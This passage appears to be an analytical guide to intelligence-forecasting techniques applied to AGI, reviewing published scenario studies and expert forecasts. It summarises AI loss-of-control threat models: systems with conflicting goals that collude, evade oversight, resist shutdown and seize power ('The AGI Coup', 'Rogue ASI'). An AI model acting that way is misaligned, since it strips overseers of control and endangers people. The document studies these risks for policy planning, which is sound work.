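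A related background assumption of Taylor's 1988 study was that no scientific breakthrough would give one nation "the ultimate power of intimidation" over all the others. An AGI that gave one country a decisive military lead would break that assumption, but AGI that reached many countries at about the same time might not. So it may be a mistake to treat AGI as a single event. Analysts could place its arrival inside the cone and one country's monopoly over it outside.

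People also use "wild card" more loosely. A think-tank report, *Scenarios of Evolving Global Order*, applies the term to AI because the technology could do both good and harm. Used this way, the term means that AI's effects are uncertain, not that its arrival is implausible.

### How wide is "plausible"?

The fourth step depends on what analysts think "plausible" means. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested how 264 graduates recruited online interpreted the word. Each participant saw diagrams of the forces affecting British house prices and COVID-19 deaths, along with a current figure for each. They then gave a high and a low value for some months ahead. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" values and another "surprising" values.

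For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values varied with how complicated the diagram was. It was £66,000 to £85,000 with "probable", £83,000 to £100,000 with "plausible", and £174,000 to £213,000 with "surprising". The small difference between "probable" and "plausible" was statistically significant for house prices but not for COVID-19 deaths. On both topics, ranges were wider with "surprising" than with either of the other words.

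The participants were not intelligence analysts, they worked alone for about 20 minutes, and the task came from the matrix method. A wider range also isn't necessarily better. Still, the result suggests that analysts using the cone may get little more than the futures they already thought probable if they ask for plausible alternatives. They could ask for surprising alternatives in the fourth step instead of leaving surprise to the wild card at the end.

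### Cone diagrams and forecast intervals

Many people know the cone only as a diagram. In KnowledgeWorks' *A Tool for Exploring Plausible, Probable, Possible and Preferred Futures*, the widest range contains everything possible, with plausible and probable futures as narrower categories. There is also a preferred future, which comes from the group's values rather than its assumptions. The diagram is useful for starting a conversation, but it has no steps for getting from a driver to a scenario. Alberta CoLab's *Cone of Plausibility* has groups develop scenarios by another method first, then plot how far each one is from the probable future. Participants judge the distances themselves, so a scenario near the edge is one they found strange, but not necessarily an unlikely one.

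A statistical forecast can also look like a cone on a chart, because its range usually widens over time. Unlike a cone of plausibility, a forecast interval has a stated probability. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 90 percent chance that the three largest owners of advanced computing power will hold between 40 and 85 percent of it in December 2031 (invented figures). Nobody can judge that probability from one result, but if the forecaster makes 100 such forecasts on separate questions and only 60 of the intervals contain the answer, the intervals are too narrow.

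If the real 2031 falls outside a cone of plausibility, analysts have no stated probability to help them judge whether they drew the boundary badly or something very unlikely happened. They can still put an interval on a single measurable driver before they choose which assumptions to change. In this example, the low end of the interval is 40 percent, where three companies would no longer hold most of the computing power, so the alternative with many owners is worth writing a scenario about.

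## How do what-if and high-impact/low-probability analysis differ, and is AGI still a low-probability event?

Analysts drawing a cone of plausibility consider the unlikely event last, as the wild card, but what-if analysis and high-impact/low-probability analysis both start with it. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a list of indicators. The main difference is that in what-if analysis, analysts imagine the event has already happened and look back on it, while in high-impact/low-probability analysis, they treat it as still to come and look for ways to prevent it or reduce its effects.

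### The two procedures

In *A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA recommends a what-if when a confident judgment rests on limited information or unproven assumptions. The main steps are:

1. State the conventional analytic line.
2. Assume that the unlikely event has happened.
3. Choose triggers that could have started it, such as a leader's death or an economic shock.
4. Reason backward from the event, saying what must have happened at each stage. There is usually more than one path.
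5. List indicators for each path and check them from time to time.

The analysts don't estimate how likely the event is. They consider the consequences of each path, but only briefly, because they accepted from the start that the event matters.

The CIA recommends high-impact/low-probability analysis when analysts and policymakers are convinced that an event is unlikely and have given little thought to what it would do. The fall of the Shah of Iran and the reunification of Germany both once looked like that. The steps are:

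1. Define the outcome precisely and justify studying it by its consequences.
2. Work out one or more plausible paths to it.
3. Add triggers or changes of momentum, preferably from a brainstorm among people with varied experience.
4. List indicators for each path.
5. Identify factors that could deflect a bad outcome or encourage a good one.

What-if analysis sets likelihood aside, which is useful when a group cannot agree on it. A specialist who thinks an event is impossible has to look for the least implausible way it could happen instead of arguing that it can't. Reasoning backward from the event also identifies necessary conditions. If a path requires a company to have bought a huge number of chips by 2029 and the company hasn't done so by then, analysts can drop that path.

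A policymaker can't learn from a what-if how much to worry, and working out the details may make the event seem more likely, as Heuer warned in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*. The weakness of high-impact/low-probability analysis is that its name includes an estimate, "low-probability", which none of the five steps requires anyone to check.

### Japan, Yugoslavia and a narcotic

The CIA's handbook uses two forecasts to show why unlikely events deserve this kind of attention. In one, made on 27 November 1941, Stanley Hornbeck, a senior adviser at the State Department, offered odds of five to one that the United States and Japan would not be at war by 15 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

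Five to one against is a probability of one in six, or about 17 percent. Hornbeck also gave three to one against war by 15 January (25 percent) and even money on war by 1 March. By his own odds, war within about three months was as likely as not, and it looked improbable only to someone who considered the first date alone. The outcome also needed a more precise definition, because "war with Japan" could have begun in many places, and American officials mostly expected an attack in Southeast Asia. A what-if that assumed a successful attack on the fleet in Hawaii would have made analysts work out how Japanese ships could get there unseen.

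In October 1990, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and probably dissolve within two. They were right, and Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the following June. The agencies also expected bitter local violence but judged a full-scale war between the republics unlikely. Wars followed in Croatia and then in Bosnia, where about 100,000 people died.

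The estimate also held that the United States and its allies could do little to preserve Yugoslav unity. That may well have been true, but limiting a war is a separate problem from saving the federation. If analysts had defined the war as the outcome and looked for factors that could deflect it, they would have had to address that problem. It's less clear that anyone would have acted. Four days before the declarations of independence, the American secretary of state was in Belgrade, still urging the republics to stay together.

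The CIA again chose its examples in hindsight, but Nate Huber, a former FBI intelligence analyst, picked an event that hasn't happened. In *Working Back from "What If?"*, an article for the US Army War College, he assumes that terrorists have used carfentanil, a powerful animal tranquilliser, as a weapon, though he stresses that he knows of no such plot. He defines four cases by how well organised and how technically skilled the attackers are, and asks what police could notice in each. A skilled person working alone would leave very few traces, while a large group without much skill would probably leave several, because its members would have to buy the drug and might fall ill from handling it.

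Huber's method is looser than the CIA's. He mostly describes four kinds of attacker rather than a chain of events, so the result resembles alternative futures analysis that starts from a what-if question. Comparing the cases is still valuable, because if one path to an event produces hardly any indicators, seeing none is only weak evidence that events aren't following that path.

### One company far ahead

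The agency in the practice question expects a few American companies to stay in control. For a what-if analysis, its analysts might assume that one company controls the most capable systems and no rival comes close. The story that follows is invented, except where it names a source.

By December 2031, the leading company's rivals have failed to match its systems for years, so they must have been unable to copy its methods or have lacked the computing power to use them. The leader must have improved at least as fast as everyone else in 2029 and 2030, or the gap would have closed. Something must have opened that gap earlier, perhaps in 2028. The leader's models may have taken over most of its research and the company stopped releasing the best ones, or the government may have become so afraid of theft that it allowed only one company to train frontier models.

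There is some evidence for the first trigger. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimate along with METR's wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. A lead could grow quickly if one company accelerated like this and the others didn't, but an estimate for Anthropic alone cannot show that this is happening.

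The analysts would then list indicators. One might be that rivals start licensing the leader's models instead of training their own. Another might be that the leader keeps computing power for its own research when it could make more money by selling customers access. This second indicator applies only to the first path, since a company with a government monopoly would have less reason to hurry.

A high-impact/low-probability paper on the same event would begin with a stricter definition, such as "before the end of 2031, one company is at least twelve months ahead of every other developer". It would then explain why the event matters. The company's executives could decide which governments get the strongest tools for cyberattack and defence, and if the leading system behaved badly, no outside system would be strong enough to help contain it.

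The paths and triggers could be the same as in the what-if analysis. The main addition is the last step, which identifies what could deflect the outcome. One such factor is fast imitation. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the best Chinese models were about four months behind the American ones on a composite of many benchmarks, although the true gap may be larger. Another factor is theft. Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training an AI that outperforms human researchers, if a company develops one soon. Theft would end the company's lead, but few American officials would welcome it, so analysts should specify which deflecting factors their readers would want.

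Developers could also agree to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories think those tools don't exist yet, so an analyst in 2026 would have to list such a slowdown as an option governments could create but don't yet have.

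### When is it worth preparing?

A policymaker who reads about an unlikely disaster has to decide whether to spend money on it. A simple rule is to prepare if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of that loss which preparation would prevent, and C is what the preparation costs. The left side is the average loss avoided.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one company's dominance would cost the country 1,000 billion dollars. The government could spend 2 billion to ensure that essential services can run without that company, which would prevent a tenth of the loss. Preparation then saves 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 billion if the event happens, so it is worth the 2 billion if the probability p is above 2/100 = 2 percent.

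An analyst who puts the probability at 5 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent should therefore both recommend the programme. They would need to settle their disagreement only if one estimate were above the 2 percent threshold and the other below it. This is a good reason to work out the threshold before debating the probability, though most groups debate the probability first.

The result is just as sensitive to r, which gets much less attention. If the programme would prevent only 1 percent of the loss, the threshold rises to 20 percent. If it would prevent only a tenth of 1 percent, the threshold is 200 percent, so the programme would cost more than it saves even if the event were certain. Severe consequences are enough reason to write the paper, but not to fund the programme unless somebody has found a measure that works. The cost and the probability must cover the same period. A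 programme that costs 2 billion a year for five years has a C of 10 and needs a 10 percent chance over those five years.

The rule becomes unhelpful when L has no reasonable upper limit. If an analyst treats human extinction as a nearly infinite loss, the rule will justify almost any expense to prevent almost any scenario that leads to it. Governments also have limited budgets, and a hundred unlikely events could each satisfy the rule. They would need to rank the measures by how much loss each one prevents per dollar, and to ask whether they could safely wait for clearer warning.

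*Wildcard scenarios* (2026), published on The Strategist, an Australian defence think-tank's website, describes a test that needs no probabilities. Leaders imagine several extreme events and ask what they would regret not having done. A measure that makes sense in many of them is probably worth taking. The test is a good way to find candidate measures, much like testing a policy against all four worlds of a matrix. But after a disaster people regret skipping nearly every precaution, including those that weren't worth the expense, so leaders still need to check the candidates with something like the arithmetic above.

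### Who thinks AGI is unlikely?

In late 2026, people disagree about whether AGI is improbable, and their answers depend partly on what they mean by AGI and which year they have in mind.

The broadest recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists forecast whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happened,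 the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave it an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it isn't the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. The overall chance by 2050 is closer to 0.80 × 0.50, or 40 percent, and the chance by 2039 is about 20 percent. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying a group's medians. The chance by December 2031 must be lower still. American agencies would call that "very unlikely", their term for 5 to 20 percent, so a high-impact/low-probability paper on AGI would be appropriate.

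Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a very different answer on 10 November 2026. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress down much.

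Part of the gap comes from definitions. A system that a company built and kept to itself could meet the AI Futures Project's definition but not the institute's, which requires a commercial product and the agreement of most panellists. However, the AI Futures Project requires more skill, since its system has to beat top experts, not just 90th-percentile professionals. Most of the disagreement is probably about how fast AI will improve.

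Forecasts made a few months apart can also differ a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50 percent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. METR then published a report, and the group calculated from it that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given that speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. If METR is right, an event that this small group of specialists considered low-probability has already happened.

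Other forecasts from November fall between these positions. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discuss whether, before 2029, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent, and Erdil puts it at around 20 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

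| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals | 80% before 2100; about 20% by 2039 (calculated) |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
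| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Recent AI progress has been closer to the faster forecasts than to the slower ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. In the institute's own survey, for example, all three groups on the panel expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80 percent reliability would take a person between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that had reached three hours and six minutes.

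This evidence concerns short-term forecasts and may not carry over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record on AGI itself, and they warn that a question's wording has a large effect on the answers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when every occupation could be fully automated, although the two questions sound nearly the same.

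Even so, calling AGI by December 2031 a low-probability event has become hard to defend. The lowest estimate comes from a panel that answered before the latest acceleration, and its members' forecasts on a related question had just proved too slow. Erdil argued the sceptical side of his debate but still gave 20 percent for a date three years earlier, which is slightly higher than the chance Hornbeck gave to war with Japan by mid-December. An agency that disagrees can still write a "high-impact, low-probability" paper, but it should justify calling the probability low.

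A what-if works better here because the agency and its readers don't have to agree on a probability. It can also start from a narrow event, such as one company automating its research and keeping the result secret. RAND's crisis exercises on AGI similarly put participants in the middle of an event.

### How likely is a loss of control?

One assumption behind the agency's line is that companies can still stop their own systems. If that assumption failed, the result would be disastrous, but estimates of such a disaster are lower and more scattered. In the 2023 survey, the largest, researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. The question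 had no end date. The same paper reports a mean of 50.5 percent for a similar question put to the audience at a Harvard event, but these people had chosen to attend a discussion of the risk.

Individual researchers have since estimated the probability of related outcomes. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) lists three such estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, and the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives another. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports an estimate by Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board.

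| Person | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | 2027 | About 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years | Reportedly 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

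Averaging this column would be meaningless because the estimates cover different outcomes and time periods. An AI could take over without killing everyone, and a 10 percent chance in one year is far more alarming than a 10 percent chance over an unlimited period. The people in the table know the technology well, but they aren't a representative sample of any group. They are included because journalists and essayists found their views worth repeating.

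In September, Christiano spoke only of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). By mid-November, he put the chance at one in three that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). If his 10 percent for takeover rests on the same conditions, and a takeover would require such a system, the two figures imply about a 30 percent chance (0.10/0.33) of a takeover once the system exists. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that he gives a 50 percent chance of things ending disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That could be consistent with his other estimates, since it has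 no one-year limit and "disastrously" may cover more than a takeover.

High-impact/low-probability analysis suits loss of control better than it suits AGI. The analysts would need to pick one outcome and a date. An invented example is "before the end of 2031, a developer is unable to shut down one of its own systems for 30 days." All the estimates above exceed the 2 percent threshold in the worked example, which assumed that preparation would prevent a tenth of the loss. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He recommends that companies pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. A paper on loss of control would have to estimate how much of the danger such a pause would remove, which is harder than judging whether the danger exceeds 2 percent.

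### When a stall is the unlikely event

Some organisations already plan around very fast progress. For them, a paper on the sudden arrival of AGI would only repeat their existing analytic line, and they have neglected the possibility of a long stall. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but he worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it has no fallback when progress takes longer.

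A what-if for such an organisation could assume that in December 2031 the best AI systems are only slightly better than those of late 2026. A war or financial crisis might have cut off the supply of chips. Governments might have agreed to a pause and kept to it, a possibility that Lifland and colleagues exclude from their forecasts by assuming no substantial slowdown. The cause might also be technical. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* considers that training data could run short, or that AI could become skilled enough to do the work but not trustworthy enough to do it unsupervised.

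The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) takes the doubts seriously. One reader who uses AI at work every day wrote that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel himself has long argued that models are less productive than they could be because they lack basic abilities to learn. If developers never fix that, AI could keep improving on tests while companies still need people for most jobs.

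A stall must be long to count as contrarian. By Lifland and colleagues' figures, there is a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts will not arrive before 2028, so a delay of a year or two is an ordinary possibility even for them. Five years with almost no progress would count as contrarian, and few people in this group seem to have worked out what effects it would have.

A stall could leave companies that borrowed to build data centres unable to repay their loans, and officials who had heard that AGI was a year away might ignore the next warning. It could also undermine the agency's judgment about who will be in control in 2031. If the leading companies stopped improving, their rivals would have five years to catch up, and control could pass from a few American companies to dozens of developers around the world.

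## How have analysts applied these techniques to AGI?

Intelligence agencies classify most of their work, so outsiders cannot tell how often their analysts have used a what-if or a cone of plausibility on AGI. Most public examples come from think tanks, or from workshops they held with governments. The people who write them don't have to follow an agency's rules on stating likelihood, and they often write to get officials' attention rather than to answer an official's question. RAND, a Canadian workshop and a European think tank have each produced a set of scenarios about AGI or something more powerful. None of them named any of the four techniques, although all three followed some steps of alternative futures analysis.

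### A Canadian intelligence assessment

In May 2023, Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat wrote a two-page inventory of AI risks. The secretariat is part of the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. The Foreign Interference Commission (2024) released the inventory in September 2024 while investigating foreign meddling in Canadian politics.

The analysts judged that hostile states, extremists or criminals would "almost certainly" use AI to spread disinformation, attack computer networks, strengthen armed forces, make weapons and spy on people. They were less sure about the effects. They judged that AI would "likely" enable new autonomous weapons, but said only that it "could" increase the risk of small groups obtaining chemical or biological weapons, and noted that it might not remove every obstacle. They left open whether AI would help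 cyberattackers more than defenders.

The inventory doesn't mention AGI or describe alternative futures. The analysts wrote that AI's longer-term future was highly uncertain and that there was a "likelihood" of unexpected leaps in capability, which could surprise governments. They did not estimate that likelihood or describe a leap. Taylor treated his wild cards much the same way. Two pages leave little room to describe alternative futures, though, and the secretariat may have covered AGI in papers that are still secret.

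### RAND's eight worlds

In July 2025, RAND published a much longer study, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, in which Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight worlds that AGI might bring about. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and they assume from the start that it is possible and will transform the world. This is a what-if premise, but they mostly reason forward to the consequences, whereas a what-if analyst would reason backward to the causes.

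They took inspiration from assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and three RAND colleagues set out in a 1993 manual. Planners use it to test an existing plan, in five steps:

1. List the important assumptions behind the plan.
2. Identify the ones that could fail during the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that would warn of an assumption failing.
4. Find shaping actions, which help to keep a weak assumption true.
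5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose the American government plans to rent all its AI from three American companies until 2031. The plan assumes that the three will stay ahead, but a theft of their models could end their lead. A signpost might be a foreign company offering a model suspiciously similar to one of theirs. Guarding the companies' data centres would be a shaping action, and keeping a model the government can run itself would be a hedging action.

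Pavel and colleagues had no plan to test, so they applied the method to eight stories about imagined worlds. After each story, they discuss the assumptions it depends on and sometimes admit that one is shaky. They write that the method helped them find signposts, but they don't list events to watch for, and they deliberately avoid basing specific policy recommendations on the assumptions. Their work is closer to a key assumptions check than to the full five steps.

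The team read the literature, drafted a few scenarios, and discussed them with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, in confidential interviews of about an hour each. The drafts were about whether people manage to govern AGI. In one, human control leads to a "New Renaissance" of discovery. In others, AI takes over, a single country or alliance dominates, or nonstate groups gain control of AGI, leaving states weak and societies fragmented.

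The interviews changed this structure. Experts kept returning to how many actors would develop AGI, and they generally disliked reducing the outcome to the United States winning or losing. Some wanted one international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, while others wanted the United States to stay permanently ahead with a group of trusted partners. Nearly all the experts worried that society would cope badly even with AGI that did what people wanted.

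The final matrix has two rows for how centralized development is and four columns for the geopolitical outcome.

| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens its adversaries | AGI weakens both | Development is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One developer leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

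In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. It helps defenders as much as attackers, so its spread doesn't upset the military balance. The United States and its allies adopt it quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals, who fall behind. The authors aren't sure that leading would be such an advantage, because a country that copied the leader a little later might get most of the benefits.

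In the "Cold War 2" scenario, AGI remains so expensive that only the United States and China can keep up. They reach rough parity, try to cut each other off from research and equipment, and don't trust each other enough to cooperate on safety. The authors suggest that informal talks between non-governmental experts could reduce the danger.

"The Wild Frontier" reverses the assumption about cost. Chips are easy to get, thieves or developers spread the best models, and companies, criminals and political radicals all use AGI for their own ends. Dealing with many disruptions at once drains the United States' resources. The authors compare this to the 1960s, when American officials feared that many more countries would soon build nuclear weapons.

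In "The Corked Bottle", an accident such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI and allows international monitoring of their data centres. The United States and China both sign but continue developing AGI, though more slowly.

The first scenario in the centralized row is "The New '90s", named after the decade when the United States had no serious rival. AI helps attackers more than defenders in this world, so the American government takes direct control of development instead of letting the technology spread. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it.

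In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI makes up for some old weaknesses of dictatorship. China's government can plan better, monitor dissidents with near-perfect accuracy and replace workers with loyal machines. Subordinates often tell a dictator what he wants to hear, but an AI adviser might tell him the truth. Meanwhile, the United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and civil unrest.

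"The AGI Coup" is about loss of control. A few companies race ahead with weak safeguards, and their AI systems cooperate with one another until people depend on them too much to switch them off. The story assumes that AI systems can develop goals that conflict with people's interests, that human oversight and technical fixes fail to stop them, that the systems can collude, and that together they can overthrow governments. The authors find the last assumption hard to assess and don't try to explain how a takeover would happen, which a what-if analysis would require.

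"Mushroom Cloud Computing" describes a scenario in which China's leaders fear that the United States is about to gain a permanent advantage. They might respond by threatening to take Taiwan, where factories make many of the most advanced chips. The paper compares China's position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, with the important difference that China has nuclear weapons. It adds that leaders' beliefs about AGI could cause a war regardless of what AGI can actually do.

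Both axes of the CIA's matrix are drivers, but in this one, one axis is a driver and the other is the outcome. Since every outcome appears in both rows, a reader can't predict the outcome from the number of developers. The stories diverge because of other assumptions, such as how much AGI costs, whether it favours attackers, and whether people can control it. The authors conclude that centralization is "perhaps the most crucial factor". They may be right, but their conclusion comes from the interviews, in which many experts considered centralization critical, rather than the matrix.

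A policymaker would also learn little about a world without AGI from the two stories in the "halted" column. Development continues under the treaty in "The Corked Bottle", and "Mushroom Cloud Computing" ends with the threat of war, before development has clearly stopped.

Pavel and colleagues give no probabilities for their eight scenarios. They chose the scenarios for their impact, describe the effects they focus on as "perhaps unlikely but significant", and stress that the scenarios aren't predictions. They reason as in high-impact/low-probability analysis, and quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in a foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". That is a good reason not to dismiss a scenario for being strange, but some strange scenarios are improbable, and readers have to guess which of the eight those are.

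The interviewers asked the experts which of the draft outcomes was most likely. The published summary covers the themes of their answers but doesn't say how many chose each outcome. Those counts wouldn't have applied to the eight final scenarios, which differ from the drafts, but they would have shown what 26 well-informed people expected. Most were AI experts, and the authors acknowledge that the scenarios may share their blind spots.

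Choosing stories for their impact can also leave out ordinary outcomes. The agency in the practice question expects a few American companies to control the most capable systems in 2031, but none of the eight worlds ends that way. The closest is "The New '90s", in which the companies build AGI but the government directs them.

### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a day to discuss how AI might threaten national security by 2030. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies. The Privy Council Office, whose analysts had written the 2023 inventory, hosted the meeting with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the scenarios and the discussion.

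The organisers sent participants a background paper with the scenarios in advance, so the group, unlike one following the CIA's procedure, explored futures that others had already selected. The organisers used three drivers:

- **Capability** has five possible levels in 2030. AI could stall, plateau, keep improving fast, reach AGI, or reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), which vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks.
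- **Controllability** is either high or low.
- **The number of leading developers** is many, a few, or one.

These allow 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which Cass-Beggs and da Mota selected five scenarios. The method is a small morphological analysis, although they call it a scenarios approach.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who controls it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Only slightly better than in 2026 | Many developers and users | Misuse as AI spreads |
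| Precarious Precipice | Much better, but short of AGI | Mostly its users | People gradually lose their role in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | Two or more rivals | War between them |
| Hyperpower | ASI | One company or government | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | Nobody | Human extinction |

ASI appears in six of the 30 combinations but in three of the five scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately gave it more weight because they think governments neglect the extreme cases. They left out futures that stop at AGI because they expect that stage to be brief. Once a developer has one system as capable as a human expert, it can run many copies at high speed, and these copies could soon develop a more capable system.

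They give no probabilities for the scenarios, but their comments amount to a rough forecast. They call the assumption behind AI Stall "highly unrealistic" and include it only to set a lower limit. They also consider it highly unrealistic that people could control an ASI by 2030, which Hypercompetition and Hyperpower both require. They include these two because some companies and policymakers are aiming for a controllable ASI. They don't call Precarious Precipice or Rogue ASI unrealistic. The table lists all five scenarios without showing the doubts about three of them.

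In the Precarious Precipice scenario, by 2030 AI can do coding and engineering tasks that take a human expert several hours or days. This part of the scenario may come early, because the model that METR measured in May 2026 could already do software tasks that take an expert about three hours.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. They ask readers to set likelihood aside and consider "What if they occurred?" Despite the wording, this is closer to high-impact/low-probability analysis than to what-if analysis, because they concentrate on consequences and how to prevent them. The 5 percent argument justifies drawing up a plan, which is cheap, but does not by itself justify an expensive measure.

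The participants discussed the scenarios in groups. For AI Stall, they thought that wider use of existing systems would be enough to transform national security. For Precarious Precipice, they worried that people would forget how to do the work they had automated. For an ASI controlled by one American company or government, several named a nuclear attack as the main risk, since a rival might strike before the gap became too large. Another participant suggested that the owner could pretend to destroy the ASI and keep using it in secret.

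Participants' assumptions also strongly affected the discussion of Hyperpower. The American and Chinese versions differed only in which country had the ASI. In the American version, some participants thought the ASI might solve most of the world's problems, and others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will. In the Chinese version, participants identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They might have good reasons to fear an authoritarian government more, but an ASI that could cure diseases could presumably do so whichever country had it.

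Some of this difference came from the assumption that the United States would remain Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, a few participants suggested hoping to be on the Americans' good side. If the group had started with a key assumptions check, it could have treated the alliance as a driver and also discussed a hostile American ASI.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main conclusion is that governments should prepare now for the full range of scenarios, including the possibility of AGI or ASI within five years. Their recommendations include preventing anyone from developing AGI or ASI until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. They also use the policy test from alternative futures analysis to sort policies into "no regrets" measures that would help in most scenarios, such as better defences against cyberattacks, and "necessary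 bets" that mainly address one scenario.

Normally, a government would adopt the no-regrets measures and keep the bets ready in case it needed them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that it may be necessary to start both as soon as possible, since AI could advance suddenly and the cost of acting is "relatively modest". They don't estimate that cost. Some of the bets also conflict. The bet for AI Stall is to promote rapid adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one for Precarious Precipice is to agree on international limits to how much of society AI may automate. A government could prepare both bets but could hardly carry out both fully at once.

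People can overstate conclusions like these when they cite them. In August 2026, the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian policy network, published a paper saying the exercise had concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had written of "the possibility" of such systems, as part of a wider range of possibilities. They also warned that what they wrote didn't necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. Someone who read only the later paper could easily think that the Privy Council Office had forecast AGI by 2030.

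### Ten endings from nine switches

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five core scenarios with two endings each. The Centre has also published a detailed account of how its researchers chose the scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. They identified 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each of the nine is either on or off.

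| Driver | On if |
|---|---|
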